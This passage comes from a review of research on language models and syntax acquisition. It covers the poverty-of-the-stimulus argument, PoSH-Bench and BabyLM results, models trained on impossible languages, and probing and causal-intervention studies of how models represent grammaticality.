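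The standard example is the yes/no question. From pairs like "The dog can swim" and "Can the dog swim?", a child could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking can swim". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?", while moving the first one gives "\*Is the dog that barking can swim?" By one estimate, sentences that show which rule is correct make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children apply the correct rule consistently from about age four and a half.

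Experiments with language models, such as those on islands, bear on step 4. If a model without built-in grammar learned the rule from about as much text as a child encounters in speech, that text would be enough for some general-purpose learner, and step 5 would no longer follow. Children might still learn differently, with inborn biases and without the cues that the model relied on. If the model failed, the result would also be inconclusive, because another general-purpose learner might succeed.

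### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test four phenomena that linguists often use in this argument. It has 4,500 pairs made from templates and common words.

| Phenomenon | Example |
|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? / \*Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / \*Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
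| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself / \*himself |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? / \*Who do you wanna laugh? |

The last example depends on a gap between "want" and "to" in "Who do you want to laugh?" "Who" is the subject of "laugh" and belongs in that gap, so the two words can't contract to "wanna".

The researchers estimate that children have heard 10 to 50 million words by the age of three to five. They assembled corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech and the rest stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. The share of words that come from speech addressed to children falls from 40% in the smallest corpus to 18% in the largest. They made two versions of each corpus. They removed all direct evidence for the four phenomena from one, and in the other they put such sentences back at their natural rate, about 0.2% for question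 formation and 0.07% for binding. There is also a 100-million-word corpus, which has no filtered version. The researchers used Wikipedia text of the same sizes for comparison.

The table gives the accuracy of transformers in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Words | Training text | Islands | Question formation | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Filtered | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
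| | Unfiltered | 67.9 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| | Wikipedia | 68.0 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 25.6 |
| 30 million | Filtered | 72.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| | Unfiltered | 78.9 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| | Wikipedia | 76.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
| 50 million | Filtered | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| | Unfiltered | 76.2 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| | Wikipedia | 75.7 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| 100 million | Unfiltered | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
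| | Wikipedia | 77.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 65.7 |

The transformers trained on 10 million words with no direct evidence score significantly above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn rules of sentence structure from indirect evidence alone. Results from the other models they trained on the same filtered text cast doubt on part of this conclusion.

| Model, 10 million words, filtered | Islands | Question formation | Binding | "Wanna" |
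|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 58.3 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
| LSTM | 74.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Transformer | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |

The 5-gram model beats the transformer on question formation and almost equals it on "wanna". It uses only the previous four words and has no representation of clauses, so it can't have learned which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. It must be using short word sequences. For instance, "\*Did the man who the boy see will leave?" contains "see will", which is unlikely in any sentence.

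A score above chance therefore proves only that the model has picked up some cue to the right answer from the text, and that cue may not be the grammatical rule. Statistical significance doesn't show that the model learned the rule either, because with 1,000 binding pairs and three training runs, even a score of 52.8% is significant.

A single cue can determine a model's score on a whole category. When trained on 50 million words, the 5-gram model scored 74.6% on "wanna" with filtered text and 5.8% with unfiltered text. The two corpora have the same number of sentences and differ in only a small fraction of them, and Yang and colleagues count no direct evidence for "wanna" in either. All the models' scores on this category should be interpreted with caution.

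The island results hold up against the 5-gram model, which the transformer beats by 10 points and the LSTM by 16. The evidence for binding becomes convincing with more text. After training on 50 million words without direct evidence, the transformer scores 65.1% and the 5-gram model 43.1%. There is thus some evidence that a general-purpose learner can learn about islands and binding from a child-sized amount of text, but no comparable evidence for question formation, the best-known case.

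Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. At 10 million words, it changed the transformer's scores for question formation and binding by less than one point. One possible reason is that the sentences providing this evidence are complicated, so removing them also makes the text simpler to learn from. The source of the text mattered more for "wanna", which occurs in only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus. Yang and colleagues also report an advantage over Wikipedia for question formation, but their measured accuracies are higher with Wikipedia at every size, for both transformers and LSTMs.

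### Slower than children

The following figures for children come from earlier experiments, which Yang and colleagues collected.

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½ years) | 89.4% (6 to 6½ years) |
| Gaps in relative clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4 years) | 92.5% (4 to 5 years) |
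| Gaps in adverbial clauses | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) |

Children in these experiments produced sentences or acted out their meaning, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with pair accuracy. It is more informative to compare how scores change. Children improve greatly at forming questions within about two years, while the transformer's score falls from 55.0% to 51.9% as the unfiltered text grows tenfold. The transformer does improve on binding, but it reaches only 73.1% with 100 million words of text, which is more words than most estimates of what a child has heard by the age of five.

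Perhaps the models lack a helpful bias. Yang and colleagues tried to supply one in three ways, using 10 million words of filtered text:

- They first trained a model on strings of nested brackets, which might prepare it for nested clauses.
- They used grammatical analyses to guide a model's attention towards words that are close together in the sentence structure.
- They made a model concentrate on recent words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, to imitate a child's growing memory.

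Guidance from sentence structure gave the best results on BLiMP and two other broad test sets, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the gains were much smaller and depended on the phenomenon. Guided attention helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. Each bias could be built into a model in many other ways, so these results don't rule out that the biases could help. But they show that a higher BLiMP score is a poor sign of progress on the phenomena central to the argument.

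### The BabyLM challenge

A yearly competition called BabyLM has led many researchers to study small training corpora. Since 2023, teams have trained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words and compared their scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the fourth edition, which has a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests, which still include BLiMP, along with comparisons of models to people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

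*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three editions and related work. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the highest BLiMP scores: 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. Individual people match 88.6% of the labels. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. A standard GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, reached 75% with 100 million words, so the design of the learner can matter more than a tenfold increase in text. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track also fills in hidden words, and it adjusts which words it hides during training.

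These scores are close to human ones, but the training conditions are less childlike than the word counts suggest. The rules now allow ten passes through the corpus, so a model can process a billion words in the larger track. The organisers of an early edition defended repetition by arguing that people can return to what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption about children. The texts also differ from a child's experience. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and the 2025 winner of the small track used none.

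Speech to children doesn't seem to give models a general advantage in grammar. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the text was speech to children or Wikipedia. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, cite earlier work in which its apparent benefits for grammar disappeared after the researchers controlled for word frequency. In their own tests of verb meanings, shuffling the words in every training sentence harmed models trained on speech to children less than models trained on written text, but training on conversation between adults gave much of the same protection.

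Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn by different computations, since a realistic model should benefit from realistic input. That inference depends on the assumption that speech to children matters for their learning, which researchers dispute. In some communities, adults only rarely address young children directly. The review's narrower conclusion, that BabyLM results don't refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is better supported, because the models do much worse on the phenomena that motivate the argument than on BLiMP. The results also don't prove that inborn grammar is necessary.

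### Languages that people could not learn

If models learn as people do, they should have trouble with languages that people can't learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by turning the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus into several artificial languages and training GPT-2 models on each.

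Some of the languages shuffle the words of every sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme for each sentence length. Others reverse all or part of a sentence. The most subtle ones use a rule based on counting. In a control version, a marker for singular or plural directly follows the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In a counting version, the marker comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

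GPT-2 had the highest perplexity on randomly shuffled text, followed by text shuffled by a fixed scheme. Shuffling within groups of three tokens raised perplexity much less, and it was always lowest on unaltered English.

The result for random shuffling is weak evidence about GPT-2 in particular. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so random order can add as much as 22 bits of uncertainty to a ten-word sentence for any learner. A fixed shuffling scheme adds none, because it can be reversed to recover the original sentence. The higher perplexity on languages shuffled by a fixed scheme is therefore better evidence of a bias in the model, probably towards languages in which related words are close together.

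Perplexity was only slightly higher for the counting languages than for their control. A more precise test measured the surprisal of the marker, which was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb. But the models also learned to predict the marker four words later, and they did better when the rule counted tokens, units that people don't use, instead of words. Kallini and colleagues are right that GPT-2 doesn't learn all these languages equally well, but their results also show that it can learn a kind of rule that linguists consider impossible for people.

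In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) used languages that are merely unlikely. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, usually have prepositions, while languages with the opposite order, like Japanese, usually put the equivalent words after the noun. Xu and colleagues reversed one of five such word orders at a time in 100 million words of English or Japanese Wikipedia, then trained GPT-2 and a masked model on each version.

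By the end of training, perplexity was significantly higher than for the natural order in only one of the ten altered languages, the English version with objects before verbs. Over the whole of training, all five altered versions of English had higher perplexity than the natural order, but none of the Japanese ones did. The difference was clearest on minimal pairs that contrasted the correct and incorrect order of the altered phrases, where accuracy averaged over training was significantly higher for the natural order in all ten comparisons.

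Errors in the altered text could explain some of this. The program that swapped the phrases relied on automatic grammatical analysis, and between 4% and 45% of its swaps differed from a human annotator's, depending on the language and the phrase. Many of these differences were minor, and the similar final perplexities suggest that the altered languages weren't much less predictable overall. If the slower learning is real, a general-purpose learner can share a human leaning towards common word orders without any built-in grammar. This leaning didn't prevent the models from learning other orders, since they chose the correct order far more often than chance in every altered language.

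## What happens inside a model when it prefers the grammatical sentence?

A model's preference for the grammatical sentence doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Researchers can use test sentences to rule out a surface cue only if they have thought of that cue. With an open model, they can also look inside it for the mechanism.

A transformer processes text in layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. These vectors are the model's internal states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the last layer's vector.

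Researchers use minimal pairs to study a model's internal states in two ways. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only those states, which shows what information the states contain. They can also copy part of the internal state for one sentence into the processing of the other and check whether the output changes, which shows whether the model uses the information in that part.

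### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from old books, and made a damaged version of each. They inserted up to five random words, deleted up to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring tokens. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?" A language model classified about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences as unacceptable.

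For each sentence, they recorded the internal state h at the last token, usually the full stop, and fitted a linear probe:

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model. Such a simple classifier can't do much grammatical analysis of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the state. The researchers also chose the best layer using only corpus sentences and their damaged versions, so they built the probe without linguists' examples.

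They compared the probe with mean log-probability in six base models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for two of them. AUC again measures how well a score separates unpaired sentences. BLiMP-NL is the Dutch set.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, probability | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Gemma 2 9B, probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
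| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |
| BLiMP-NL, AUC | 0.61–0.63 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.73–0.74 |
| BLiMP, pair accuracy | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP-NL, pair accuracy | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.83–0.84 |

The probe's advantage is clearest on unpaired sentences, which probability separates poorly. On English pairs, the advantage depends partly on how you score probability. Renduchintala and Bhatia report a BLiMP accuracy of 83.4% for the closely related Llama 3 8B, almost as high as the probe's. On Dutch pairs, probability did better than the probe in all four models tested. Pairing sentences cancels most of the differences in topic and wording that distort probability, so the probe has less to add. This probe was also trained only on English sentences.

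In all six models, the probe beat probability on BLiMP's polarity items and argument structure. For Gemma 2 9B, using the probe instead of probability raised accuracy from 71% to 91% on polarity items and from 65% to 85% on argument structure. The probe did worse than probability on ellipsis and reflexive agreement.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on damaged text simply detects anything odd. They used pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was much worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence. Its scores are also not just probability in another form. Their correlation with log-probability on BLiMP was only 0.23 to 0.31, and giving the probe log-probability as an extra input brought no consistent improvement.

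### One direction for many kinds of error

Li and Kim used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the states of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, then took the difference:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

After centring the states on zero, they classified a sentence with state x as grammatical if θ · x was positive. For example, if each state had only two numbers and the averages were (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones, θ would be the difference, (4, 2). A new sentence with state (1, −1) would give θ · x = 4 − 2 = 2 and count as grammatical.

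They first calculated θ from LI-Adger sentences, which illustrate many different rules, and tested it on BLiMP. A probe succeeded on a paradigm if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of paradigms for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3 14B. However, a probe could succeed without being very accurate. In five of the strongest models, successful probes on English classified only about 67% of single sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

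A probe could also succeed by picking up some other difference between the two groups of sentences. In the invented pair "The sisters bake bread" and "\*The sister bake bread", the subjects differ, but nothing is wrong until "bake". A probe that responded to plural subjects would separate the sentences at the second word. Li and Kim therefore fitted separate probes just before the critical word, at the critical word and at the end of the sentence, using the 40 BLiMP paradigms in which the critical word is marked. Before the critical word, accuracy stayed within three points of that of the shuffled-label probes. These small gaps are evidence that the probes were not picking up differences earlier in the sentence. The lack of successful probes at this position is not evidence by itself, because the researchers based their five-point threshold for success on these results. At the two later positions,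 all 25 models had successful probes.

Li and Kim also fitted a probe to one paradigm at a time and tested it on the others. On average across the models, 55.9% of the combinations of training and test paradigms succeeded, and in Llama 3.1 8B 94.4% did at the end of the sentence. Leaving out combinations from the same area of grammar lowered the average success rate by only about two points. A direction calculated from agreement errors can thus help identify errors with polarity items. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within an area of grammar than across areas, so part of the information is specific to the type of error.

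The direction also works in other languages, though better in some models than in others. Li and Kim calculated it from English sentences and tested it in five models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In two Llama models, it succeeded almost as often as a direction calculated from the test language. In one OLMo model and Qwen3 4B, it succeeded much less often.

Li and Kim separated grammar from probability by training probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then fail on ordinary sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Implausible test sentences lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on average.

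Finally, they calculated a direction φ from contrasts in plausibility, truth and similar properties, and removed from θ whatever the two had in common:

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The probes worked about as well as before. When φ came from other grammatical contrasts instead, the probes could no longer identify errors, which shows that the procedure does remove shared information.

### Information that a model doesn't use

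A probe may find information that does not affect the model's output. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied vectors that encode verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur in one sentence structure rather than another. Changing the verb bias in these vectors changed which structure the model preferred. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have helped the model adapt to its context, but the model did not use these signals when it produced text.

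In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Ananth Agarwal and three colleagues trained probes to recover which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its subject. They tried three kinds of probe on 32 models, and for none of them did the probe's accuracy significantly predict the model's accuracy on BLiMP. A sample of 32 models could miss a weak relationship, but the researchers also looked at individual pairs from four hard paradigms. The probe's success at finding the relevant link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time.

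Researchers therefore have to change the information and see what happens. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues did this with single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's computation. For a sentence like "The athlete confuses", they found the value a neuron would have if the subject were "athletes". They set the neuron to that value without changing the sentence, and measured how much the model's preference shifted from "confuses" to "confuse".

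When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects in GPT-2 grew towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then disappeared. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms. They found the same two patterns in Transformer-XL but only one in XLNet. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero in the higher layers, so the mechanisms come from training.

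### Swapping one direction

Grammatical information may be spread over many neurons. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, therefore changed a direction in the whole vector. If b is the state for one sentence, s is the state at the same place in the other, and a is a direction of length 1, the new state is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives b the value that s has along a and leaves everything else in b unchanged. For example, if b · a is −2 and s · a is 3, the intervention adds 5a to b.

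Suppose that after "The author near the senators", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "are" 0.1. With the value swapped in from "The authors near the senators", it gives "is" 0.05 and "are" 0.5. The odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of "is" to 10 to 1 in favour of "are", so the effect in natural log odds is log(4 × 10), or about 3.7. An effect of zero would mean the swap did not change the odds.

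The most powerful way to find a direction was to learn it. A program adjusts the direction a, while the model stays fixed, until the swap makes the other sentence's continuation as probable as possible. But a learned direction can also create an effect unrelated to the model's own mechanism. When Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", learned directions could often produce those too. Learned directions even had effects in an untrained model.

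In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, learned directions had an average effect of 10.7, compared with 3.7 for directions from linear probes and 0.03 for random ones. After the researchers subtracted the effect on arbitrary words, the average was 3.3 for learned directions and 4.2 for probe directions. The model therefore uses some of the information that probes find. However, these probes looked for specific contrasts, such as singular and plural subjects, and not for grammaticality in general.

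Researchers can also use this method to trace how information moves through a sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but not if "The" replaces "No". In this Pythia model, the information about "No" passes to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any". Early in training, the information went straight from "No" to the prediction, and the intermediate steps appeared later.

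### Questions that reach into a coordination

Boguraev and Mahowald used learned directions to study an island that blocks some questions more than others. A question word normally can't link to a gap in only one half of a coordination, so "I know what she baked cookies and won" sounds bad. Yet "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine. In an earlier study by Fergus and colleagues, people rated questions of this kind, such as "What did she bake cookies and win?", from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated with the models' licensing interactions at 0.54 to 0.80 across 33 verb phrases.

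| Verb phrase | Human rating | GPT-2, licensing interaction | Qwen2 0.5B, licensing interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

These five come from a group that the researchers chose partly because people and models agreed on them, so the match is closer here than in the full set.

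The next question was whether models process the acceptable phrases in the same way as ordinary questions. Boguraev and Mahowald tested this in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B:

1. They gave the model pairs without a coordination, such as "I saw what she got", which can end there, and "I saw that she got", which needs an object.
2. They recorded both internal states at the same word and layer.
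3. They swapped the value along a direction a from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation.
4. Using 400 pairs, they adjusted a until the model predicted the continuation of the sentence that supplied the value. They repeated this for every word position and layer.
5. They checked the direction on 100 new pairs of the same kind.
6. They applied it without further training to coordinated phrases, such as "I saw what she went back and got".

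As a control, they also learned a direction from the same pairs with the two continuations swapped, and subtracted its effect. A method that could force any output would do equally well on both versions, so the difference would be zero.

The directions had strong effects on new ordinary questions. Their effect on coordinated phrases was larger where the licensing interaction was larger. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that models process gaps in coordinations with the same mechanism they use for ordinary gaps, and that islands block this mechanism to varying degrees.

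The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. Swapping the entire state at the last word would have an effect in log odds exactly equal to the licensing interaction, because both compare the same four probabilities. In an island, "what" and "that" lead to similar predictions, so exchanging information between them should change little. The weak effects in islands therefore add little to what the outputs already showed. The fact that a direction learned from ordinary questions works at all in "looked down and saw" is more informative.

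To study the blocking, the researchers learned a second kind of direction by swapping values between good and bad phrases. They used eight phrases of each kind, training on six and testing on the other two. The swap made the models expect a gap in bad phrases held out from training. Phrases of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the good and bad ones along this direction.

The effects often began at the first verb, before the model reached the second half of the coordination. A simple classifier given only general word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 phrases correctly. "Looked down" and "baked cookies" are different kinds of phrase, so the direction might reflect that difference instead of a rule about coordination. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge they can't rule out such cues.

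They also looked at where 100,000 short passages from old books fell along one of GPT-2's directions. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen", in which "and" joins steps of one event, were at one end, and simple lists such as "meat and bread" were at the other. They propose that GPT-2 represents these two uses of "and" differently and that people may too, which experiments on human readers could test.

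### Is likelihood all that models represent?

Katzir argued that language models have no distinction between likelihood and grammaticality. The probes are good evidence against the strongest form of this claim. Models' internal states contain information about grammaticality that sentence probability and plausibility don't explain, and in larger models much of this information is common to many kinds of error. Li and Kim think the question of whether models can represent the distinction is settled.

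A sceptic can still object that the researchers drew the distinction, not the model, since they labelled the sentences and chose a direction that separated the two groups. Neither probe study tests whether the model uses that direction, and Li and Kim leave the causal questions to later work. The interventions show only that models use specific grammatical facts, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, or whether "what" is present. A model could use these facts to predict the next word without representing grammaticality in general.

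The mechanisms may also be less abstract than a rule of grammar. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites a finding that interventions have stronger effects when both sentences have animate subjects or both have inanimate ones. If the model used a rule that linked fillers to gaps regardless of meaning, animacy would make no difference.

The probes might also be detecting local surprise. An error often makes one word very improbable, and a model could retain a trace of this until the end of the sentence. Li and Kim controlled for the probability of the whole sentence but not of its most surprising word. The results for plausibility count against this explanation, since "battle" should also be surprising after "The actor won the". A direct test would have to match the surprisal of the critical words.

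It is also unclear why a model that learns only to predict text would represent grammaticality. Li and Kim suggest that ungrammatical sentences may tend to occur together, as some researchers have proposed for false statements. Detecting one error would then help a model predict others. This would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to predict an ungrammatical sentence after many of the same kind. Li and Kim also note that the training text may include linguistics papers, such as the BLiMP paper, that label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

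If the first explanation is right, models represent grammaticality because it helps them estimate likelihood. They would still distinguish grammaticality from likelihood, contrary to Katzir's claim, but this wouldn't show that they treat an error as a mistake the way a speaker does. Researchers could test whether this information affects a model's behaviour by shifting its internal states along Li and Kim's direction, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to continue with an error or to call a sentence ungrammatical.
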